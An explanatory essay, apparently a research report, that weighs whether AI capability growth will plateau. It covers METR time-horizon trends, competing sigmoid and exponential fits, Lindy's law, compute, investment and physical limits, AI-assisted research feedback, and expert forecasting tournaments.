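Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A model's chance of success on an individual task of length h can differ from 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

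Between 2019 and early 2025, the longest AI time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR found that an exponential fitted this record much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected a sigmoid because growth showed no sign of slowing and small changes in the data produced very different ceilings.

### The case that the curve had already turned

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR had dismissed the sigmoid too quickly. They fitted a single sigmoid to METR's horizons for the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

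They also proposed a reason for the slowdown. On their account, AI companies first improved their base models by adding data and computing power, and this progress levelled off as the cost became prohibitive. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first major model trained to reason through a problem step by step before answering, and rapid gains in reasoning kept the total rising. Ge and colleagues expressed this as a product:

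Time horizon = constant × base capability × (1 + constant × reasoning capability)

Each capability follows its own sigmoid. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. After that, capabilities level off unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

The paper includes a theorem about a simplified version, in which several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together. Each sigmoid grows exponentially before its inflection point and soon afterwards adds almost nothing to the growth. With three sigmoids, the product at first grows at three times the rate of a single one, then at about twice the rate, then at the same rate, and then hardly at all. This can look like one long exponential.

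In the simplified version, however, the percentage growth rate can only fall, while in METR's record it rose. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold since. The fitted model can speed up once, when reasoning arrives, but would need another new component to do so again.

The statistical evidence for the sigmoid is weaker than it looks. Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 27 for the single sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted their sigmoid by minimising errors in the horizon itself, so the early models, with horizons of seconds or minutes, had little effect on the fit. METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling equal weight. The method greatly affects the reported error. In the paper's own table, a version of the product model with exponentials in place of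 sigmoids has an error of 2,875, although it includes METR's simple exponential as a special case and should fit at least as well when judged by the same standard.

Ge and colleagues admit that the comparison is unfair, that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their product model has more parameters than METR's. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile such forecasts are, not make a rigorous one of their own. Other passages go further, such as the abstract, which states that the data do not support exponential growth, even over shorter periods. The claim that these forecasts are fragile is correct for the reasons in the first table, but those reasons also undermine the inflection date of June 2025.

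### What later models scored

METR and people reporting its results have since given these 50% horizons:

| Model | METR published a score in | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
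| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The last row comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth per year.

The single sigmoid failed almost at once because Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded its ceiling. The fitted curve reached half its ceiling at the inflection point, two months before GPT-5 came out, so the ceiling could not have been much above four and a half hours. METR published Claude Opus 4.5's score in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the paper's data stop one model earlier.

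The product model, which multiplies two sigmoids, lasted longer because its forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until July 2026. Starting from GPT-5, that trend reaches a time horizon of roughly 7 hours by then. A sigmoid can at most double after its inflection point, so the product of two can rise less than fourfold. The model's ceiling is therefore below about 28 hours, which is less than a working week of about 40 hours.

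The exponential with a seven-month doubling time also failed, because it was too low. It implied about 4 hours in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had allowed for faster growth and still underestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that her median forecast in January was 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

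These scores are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. A sigmoid at its inflection point is only a factor of two below the exponential it first followed, so a single score this uncertain could not show whether the curve had reached that point. The trend across many models is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could still make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which has not been tested.

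The idea that reasoning gave AI a single boost has better support than the dates Ge and colleagues attached to it. On LessWrong in November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist examined the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI tests into one score. The rate of progress roughly doubled for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, which suggests that the same change caused both accelerations but reached Anthropic later. If the gains from reasoning were levelling off, OpenAI's progress should have slowed by now, but nostalgebraist found that each company's rate stayed roughly constant after its jump.

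METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably caused much of the acceleration, though it found no decisive evidence. If METR is right, the faster pace could outlast the gains from reasoning.

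### Plateaus that forecasters predicted too early

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave the Wharton School paper first place in a mock hall of fame for people who see sigmoids too soon. Second place went to the solar power forecasts in the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. Year after year, the agency forecast that solar additions would level off, but they kept growing. Third place went to the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN repeatedly expected the decline to slow, but the rates kept falling at the same pace. Alexander thinks South Korea's birth rate may have flattened in 2025.

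The ceilings that experts set for life expectancy would also have qualified for this list of failed predictions. But such a list is no more a random sample than a list of stalled technologies. It also favours people who extrapolate trends, regardless of their skill. If a trend lasts 20 years, someone who predicts its end every year will be wrong 19 times, while someone who always predicts another year of growth will be wrong only once, though that mistake may be the most serious. The solar and birth-rate forecasts show that experts can keep making the same mistake for many years, but not how likely AI progress is to stop next year.

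### Lindy's law as a default

Alexander's default for predicting when a rising curve will level off is Lindy's law, which follows from the single assumption that we are observing the trend at a random point in its lifetime.

Suppose the trend has lasted T years so far. For it to last at least t more, today must fall within the first T ÷ (T + t) of its total life. If every point is equally likely, the chance of that is:

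Chance that the trend survives another t years = T ÷ (T + t)

Alexander illustrates the reasoning with geysers. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, the formula gives an 86% chance of an eruption within the next hour. If the sign says 100,000 years, the chance is about one in 900 million.

For AI, Alexander counts seven years from 2019, which many people consider the start of the "scaling era", in which companies improved models mainly by making them larger. The chance that the trend ends within two years is therefore 1 − 7/9, or 22%. It is 42% within five years and 59% within ten. The median remaining time is seven years. Alexander calls this the average, but the average under this formula is infinite because a few trends last for an extremely long time.

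The result depends heavily on the start date:

| Method | Years elapsed | Ends within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy, from the deep-learning breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 | 14 | 12.5% | 26% | 42% |
| Lindy, from the start of the scaling era in 2019 | 7 | 22% | 42% | 59% |
| Lindy, from the first reasoning models in 2024 | 2 | 50% | 71% | 83% |
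| Rate from the eleven collected records | not used | 7.5% | 18% | 32% |

Lindy's law doesn't determine which date is right. Alexander applies it to the time until a trend "changes shape", and METR's trend changed shape in 2024, when growth sped up. A literal reading therefore supports the third row, which is the worst for anyone defending the trend. People also tend to start arguing about a trend when it becomes striking, so today may not be a random point in its duration.

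Alexander offered Lindy's law in defence of the trend. With the 2019 start date, however, the law implies a 42% chance that the trend will end within five years, more than twice the roughly 18% implied by the collected plateaus. Under the law, the yearly risk of an end is 1 divided by the trend's age in years, or about 14% for a seven-year-old trend. It would fall to 3.9%, the yearly risk in the collected records, only when the trend was about 26 years old.

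The two figures measure slightly different events. The plateaus in the collection lasted at least five years, whereas a change of shape could be a brief pause, a mild slowdown or another acceleration, so part of the 42% doesn't support a prediction of a stall. Alexander also recommends the law for forecasters who are completely ignorant, and a forecaster who has records of past technologies is not.

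A trend that is likely to stall may still reach a high level first. If it grows tenfold a year and stops after two years, it will have grown a hundredfold, which would take the horizon from one working week to about two working years.

### Whether the chart measures useful work

METR's chart could be rising steadily while the ability people care about rises more slowly. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares extrapolations of METR's chart with how well models do on real work at OpenAI and Google. The OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and the Google data from its documentation for the model Gemini 4 Argon.

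Naam uses the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. METR had not measured most of the newest models, so Naam used estimates based on ECI scores. For the same models, these estimates are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one in Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the estimate is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

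According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and more verifiable.

METR had given several reasons to expect this. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and its researchers found that AI does worse on messier work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. The human times also differ because METR's testers come to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee. A task that takes a newcomer an hour might take someone who knows the project ten minutes, so the same AI success would count as a one-hour task on METR's chart and a ten-minute task in a company's records.

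Naam also answers critics' objections that ECI may be a poor basis for the estimates, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so outsiders cannot check the second. The third matters a great deal at an 80% success rate. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Under METR's formula, if a model's 80% horizon is normally a fifth of its 50% horizon, those impossible tasks would cut the 80% horizon by another factor of five. That could explain only part of a 33-fold gap.

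A constant gap would only delay the trend, and a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that continued for years, METR's chart would be a bad guide to AI's usefulness. But the data cover only four months at one company. Employees may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold down the success rate even if the models were improving as fast as METR's chart implies.

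Other evidence also suggests that progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, which produces the ECI, found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. So models are improving at this kind of work too, but we can't tell how fast from two verbal grades.

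### The choice of scale

The shape of a curve also depends on the units. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same amount of extra heat. Without one, nobody can say whether a new model is a larger step than the last. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them 2 minutes, but past 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the length of tasks AI could complete from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold gain.

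A further problem with the inflection date of June 2025 is that it depends on the scale of the plot. A sigmoid has an inflection point if we plot the horizon in hours, but none if we plot its logarithm, because the logarithm bends downwards from the start. A true plateau, where the best models stop getting better, is flat on any scale.

### Tests that run out of hard questions

Scores can also level off because the test has no harder questions left. METR's test came close to this in 2026. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's progress report for February 2026. In January, METR (2026) warned that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, and by May it was calling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Someone who plotted only the reliable scores would have seen the record stop at about 16 hours and might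 have concluded that AI had reached a plateau. After METR added longer tasks, the best models' scores reached a working week.

Scores help show whether a test has reached its ceiling or the models have stopped improving. If the best models answer 97% of questions correctly and the remaining questions contain errors, the test can't measure further improvement. If successive models stay at 60% for years on questions that people can answer, the models have probably stopped improving at that kind of task. A harder test of the same skill is a more direct check, because models that are still improving will get different scores on it.

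Nobody has a long enough record of AI performance on work that requires judgement to look for a plateau. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

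## Whether AI faces the limits that stopped other technologies

AI's past scores can't show when the best models will stop improving, but a forecaster can check whether the causes of earlier stalls are present in AI. Most of those causes would act through AI's inputs: better chips, more money to buy them, and algorithms that need less computation to reach the same performance. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, estimate how fast each has grown:

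| Input | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5-fold | 17% |
| Spending on chips | 2.5-fold | 38% |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3-fold | 45% |
| All three multiplied | about 11-fold | 100% |

The last column compares logarithms because the three inputs multiply, giving a product called effective compute. Nobody knows exactly how effective compute translates into ability. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much of it as the last, elevenfold annual growth yields only about one step a year.

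Newer data on chip sales suggest slower growth. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The first two rows of the table together imply 3.75-fold growth. Using Epoch AI's figure instead, effective compute grows about 7.5-fold a year. Growth in chip sales slowed around when METR's time horizon began to rise faster, so a slowdown in this input does not always slow capabilities.

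### Physical limits

Computing has a physical limit somewhat like the limit on chemical energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each arithmetic operation, roughly 250 million times as much. Even if each operation had to erase 1,000 bits, chips could become 250,000 times as efficient before they reached Landauer's limit.

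Practical limits will matter much sooner. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, chips may spend more time moving data than calculating, so that each added chip helps less. Electricity is another constraint. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that the computers in the largest site operating in September 2026 could draw 946 megawatts, about 0.2% of average electricity use in the United States. A site 100 times as large would need about a fifth of the country's supply.

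These are limits on computation, and better algorithms can get more ability out of the same computation. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human abilities at that power. Some tasks do have ceilings, such as perfect play in chess, and for some problems the number of possible solutions grows so fast that extra computing power barely helps. But nobody has calculated a ceiling on general capability the way chemists can calculate the most energy that a kilogram of explosive could hold. AI's critics therefore cannot point to a known ceiling nearby, though one may exist.

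### Investment and demand

Crewed travel to the Moon ended because its only buyer stopped paying for it. AI companies have many customers, and their sales are growing quickly. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of a yearly report by the investor Nathan Benaich.

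Revenue can grow this fast and still fall short of what companies invest. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), an expert panel's assessment of the field every five years, published its third report in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, quotes its conclusion that "AI is not yet paying its way". The panel found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. The consultancy Deloitte expected AI data centres to provide up to about half of the chip industry's revenue in 2026. It considered that year's sales fairly safe because customers had already ordered the chips, but warned that sales in 2027 and 2028 could be very different if data centres don't earn enough.

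Spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long, even if investors stay enthusiastic, because at that rate it grows almost a hundredfold in five years. Annual spending of $500 billion would become $49 trillion, about two-fifths of the world's current economic output. Spending is thus the input most certain to level off, probably within a few years.

If spending held steady, the other two inputs in the table would still raise effective compute 4.5-fold a year, doubling it about every five and a half months instead of every three and a half. This estimate is probably too high, since researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and chip makers use their revenue from AI to develop better chips. Even so, level spending would slow AI progress rather than end it. A collapse in spending would be more serious, because laboratories would lose staff and could no longer afford large experiments.

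Existing abilities would also keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. At that minimum rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Actual prices have fallen faster. PyTorchKR reports that the cost of reaching a given test score has dropped about 47% every quarter since 2023, or nearly thirteenfold a year. By contrast, the cost of reaching orbit did not clearly fall for almost 40 years after Apollo.

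### Whether scaling is exhausted

Some technologies stall because engineers have got nearly everything they can out of one method. In AI, that method would be scaling up computation and data. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists as the panel's first main finding that scaling drove the chief advances of the past five years but is now running into shortages of data and computing power. Constantin reports that new high-quality data is running short and that computing power for the most advanced models costs too much.

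The panel expects AI to keep improving through smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time spent reasoning about each answer. This change in methods resembles the move from propellers to jets more than the end of progress in aircraft speed. The panel writes that if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks much of that change has already happened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders have usually overestimated the computation used. Anthropic benefits from the impression that progress will continue, but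 Kaplan, unlike outsiders, knows how much computation the company used.

Independent research also suggests that algorithms matter a great deal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. With that figure in place of threefold in the table of inputs, algorithms account for 58% of the growth in effective compute. Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to many small improvements that add up, and only a few to breakthroughs. Such progress is less likely to stop suddenly than progress that depends on rare discoveries.

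AI models can improve considerably after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3, were about equally good at predicting text they had not seen, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. Developers can sometimes improve results without further training. In an example from PyTorchKR, changing the tools, background information and feedback given to the Chinese model GLM-5.1 raised its score on 100 programming problems from 52.5% to 65.5%.

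High-quality human text could still run out later this decade, and models trained carelessly on their own output stop improving or get worse. One remedy is to use extra computation to improve a model's answers and then train the next model on them. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go similarly, by playing against itself. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the shortage of data to slow progress but not block it. The comparison with AlphaZero is most convincing for work such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer as easily as it can tell who won a game.

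A deeper limit could come from training AI mostly on human ideas. Genewein and colleagues consider it highly improbable that a model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity. If they are right, a single model might level off at about human ability, though millions of fast copies working together could still go further. AI systems have already produced original research within existing fields. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the proof was machine-checked. Such results show that AI can go beyond repeating what people have already found, though not that it can invent concepts as new as Newton's.

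These findings make it unlikely that the limits of pretraining alone will cause a stall. However, the newer methods could also stop producing gains, and they still depend on chips. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Regulation and deliberate delay

Developers can also choose to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) and estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

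Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its competitors are still training, which probably explains much of the difference between six weeks and three days. Lorica says Anthropic sees two related problems with any limit on pretraining. Laboratories would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and they could use the time to find better training methods.

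Governments and voters could impose a longer delay. Constantin reports that in November 2026 US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These local votes may only move construction elsewhere, but they show broad opposition. Genewein and colleagues write that accidents, military misuse or a public backlash could lead governments to limit AI's capabilities, but that competition between countries might override such limits.

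One government could end Apollo by itself. The AI100 panel finds that a small number of American and Chinese organisations dominate the most advanced AI work, so an agreement to stop would need only a few parties, but those parties are rivals. No delay to AI so far has been nearly long enough to cause a plateau.

### AI that does AI research

AI can help with AI research, whereas explosives could not help chemists invent better explosives. People who expect fast progress often cite this difference as the main reason older plateaus are a poor guide to AI. AI already writes research code, helps design chips and produces training data for later models.

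The resulting feedback does not always speed progress up. Each improvement makes AI a better researcher, but it may also leave harder problems to solve. The outcome depends on which effect is larger:

Time for the next doubling of ability = time for the last doubling × (increase in the work needed ÷ increase in research output)

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, each doubling needs 50% more work than the one before, and the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. The table shows how long later doublings take, in months, depending on how much each doubling adds to research output.

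| Added research output per doubling | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 61 | 461 |
| 20% | 15 | 29 | 89 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 100% | 9 | 3.8 | 0.9 |

Progress accelerates only if each gain in ability raises research output by more than it raises the difficulty of the next gain. In the last row, the doublings shorten so quickly that an unlimited number would fit into four years. Something else, such as the time it takes to build chips, would have to stop the process before then. In the first two rows, progress slows but never stops.

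The table leaves out the growth of other inputs. If companies also add 50% more researchers and chips during each doubling, progress stays steady even without feedback. AI can therefore keep improving fast without meeting the condition for acceleration if its other inputs grow quickly enough.

AI is also not the first technology to contribute to its own improvement. Engineers have used computers to design better computer chips for decades. Chips improved at a roughly steady exponential rate during that time, without a runaway acceleration.

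### Objections to runaway feedback

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) disputes the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this requires extremely fast growth to continue for a long time, and that supporters of the hypothesis have not given strong enough evidence for this assumption. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

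A model of this kind failed to predict world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. At times its percentage growth rate was also rising. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the trend with a curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and world population is a little over 8 billion.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries' spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014.

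The semiconductor example is weaker evidence against fast progress than it first appears. Chips kept improving exponentially through those 43 years because the industry increased its research effort by about 7% a year, enough to offset the fall in productivity. AI's inputs are growing much faster than that. Thorstad's evidence is therefore a strong reason not to assume an explosion, but only a weak reason to expect a stall.

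Genewein and colleagues add that AI could make research effort grow faster. Semiconductor companies took decades to multiply their research effort by 18, because people need years of training. A company with AI researchers as good as human ones could run 20 times as many within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing more chips. This assumes that research is held back by thinking. Researchers must also run experiments, and Kaplan's remark about computing power suggests that chips would become a bottleneck if the number of AI researchers grew much faster than the chip supply.

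In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI but doubts that this feedback is strong enough to cause runaway progress. Naam estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. Naam also argues that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that OpenAI's internal data show only weak feedback. Noah Smith, who published the essay on the blog Noahpinion, finds the argument clear but notes that it rests on many assumptions.

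Some later evidence suggests stronger feedback. Naam wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. Two months later METR reported the speed-up at Anthropic, which it tentatively attributes in large part to AI's help with research. One speed-up is still far from a runaway process. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) opposes Naam's view and calls very rapid gains after the full automation of AI research "actually quite plausible", because the known bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to prevent them.

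Naam and Epoch AI disagree much more about whether AI progress will accelerate than about whether it will plateau. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has. His argument, if entirely convincing, is a reason to reject the idea of a sudden explosion in AI progress, but it gives little reason to predict that AI will stop improving.

### Where a stall would be most likely

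The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the stall scenario, AI in 2030 is little more capable than it was when the OECD wrote the scenarios. METR's longest time horizon has more than tripled since the report came out in February 2026, so even if AI stopped improving today, it would be well above the level in that scenario.

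Genewein and colleagues discuss specific obstacles that could stall AI progress. They think the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor obstacle if AI becomes a useful researcher, and that computation can probably make up for scarce data. Cost could become a major bottleneck if progress relies entirely on scaling, but it would matter much less if most gains come from algorithms, as Kaplan reports they do.

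Their other main concern is evaluation. To improve a model, developers need a fast and reliable way to tell good work from bad, including work that people can no longer judge. Without one, self-improvement could stall or make models worse. They stress that nobody yet knows how serious any of these obstacles will be, and that current methods could reach their limits by the end of the decade.

Of the possible causes of a plateau, the difficulty of evaluating AI's work fits the existing evidence best, because AI has improved fastest on tasks where computers can check the answers. Progress may therefore plateau first in work that is slow or expensive to judge, while continuing elsewhere.

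The table compares the causes of the three well-known plateaus with the situation in AI in December 2026.

| Possible cause | Chemical explosives | Crewed travel to the Moon | Longest human life | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Main cause: the energy of chemical bonds | Makes the trip expensive but did not stop it | None known just above 122 years | Limits on chips and power, but no known ceiling on capability |
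| Lost demand | Helps explain why armies rarely use the best explosives | Main cause | Not a cause | Demand is growing, but returns don't yet justify the investment |
| Exhausted method | Yes, until nuclear weapons used a different source of energy | Not a cause | Preventing early deaths raises the record very slowly | Pretraining faces shortages, but newer methods are adding large gains |
| Regulation or deliberate delay | Not a main cause | The government chose to stop, mainly to save money | Not a cause | Short delays so far, with growing opposition to data centres |
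| Rising cost of each step | More energetic molecules tend to be less stable | Each extra kilometre per second multiplies the rocket's mass | Each extra year takes twice as many people aged 110 | Research gets harder, but AI can do a growing share of it |

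## What forecasters argued and how accurate they were

Forecasters have to weigh past stalls, fitted curves and possible obstacles against each other. In 2022, 169 people spent four months doing this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest about threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Eighty were superforecasters, people who had consistently made accurate short-range predictions in earlier tournaments. The other 89 were experts, some on AI and the rest on other risks.

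Hadshar explains that participants worked in teams, refined their forecasts over four stages and wrote down their main arguments. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers scored long-range answers by how well each person predicted what other participants would say. This method doesn't reward people for being right when most of the others are wrong.

One question asked when a single AI system would pass four tests. It had to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with people trying to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind that employers use in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play or less. Another question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The median answers were:

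| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in which one system passes all four tests | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that year | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Chance that Bostrom says AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| The same by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| The same by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

Only nine AI experts answered the question about the four tests, and only five answered the one about Bostrom. Everyone stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

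The long-range forecasts are less reliable than they look. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100, even though a later deadline can't make an event less likely. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, yet only about 26% gave it a probability of at least one half by 2070. Small differences in wording or timing changed the answers, so a median such as 2060 could easily have been a decade earlier or later.

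### Why teams expected slow or fast progress

The team that warned about unseen inflection points took its examples of plateaus from AI's own past. It wrote that earlier machine learning methods had greatly expanded what computers could do and then reached their limits, which anyone who simply extends a trend line would miss. This argument doesn't depend on whether software resembles explosives. However, AI as a whole kept gaining abilities as new methods replaced old ones.

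Other teams doubted that larger models would be enough. One called current research "a dead end for AGI", and another expected AGI to need at least one new paradigm, probably several, and thought nobody could predict when they would arrive. Teams also worried that AI would have nothing to learn from because most human behaviour has never been digitised, and that a system good at one task might not generalise to others.

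Several teams distrusted forecasters within the AI field because people had made hopeful predictions about AI for about 75 years, and bold claims by Ray Kurzweil and others had failed. That record is a good reason to discount a confident expert, but by 2022 it no longer described recent forecasting errors. Another team observed that machine learning had lately been reaching milestones earlier than people expected.

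One argument for slower progress was that spending on training runs couldn't keep growing so fast. A team calculated that if spending on the largest run kept growing at the rate at the time, it would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the entire budget of even the biggest companies. The spending trend did break, since nobody spent close to that much on a training run, but AI's abilities kept rising.

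Teams that expected fast progress relied mainly on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger models and more data will produce AGI without another theoretical breakthrough. They also noted that other forecasters were predicting earlier dates. On Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, the median date for a weak form of AGI became six years earlier during 2022. One team warned that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

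One team thought the disagreement was mainly about how much of the past to use. Members who projected from the previous year or two expected advanced AI within a decade, while those who looked at the whole history of the field expected it much later.

### Sceptics and worried participants in 2023

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account of their study, an adversarial collaboration in which eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants worked together to find out why they disagreed. The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, after the tournament. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters from the tournament, and the worried participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the field well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

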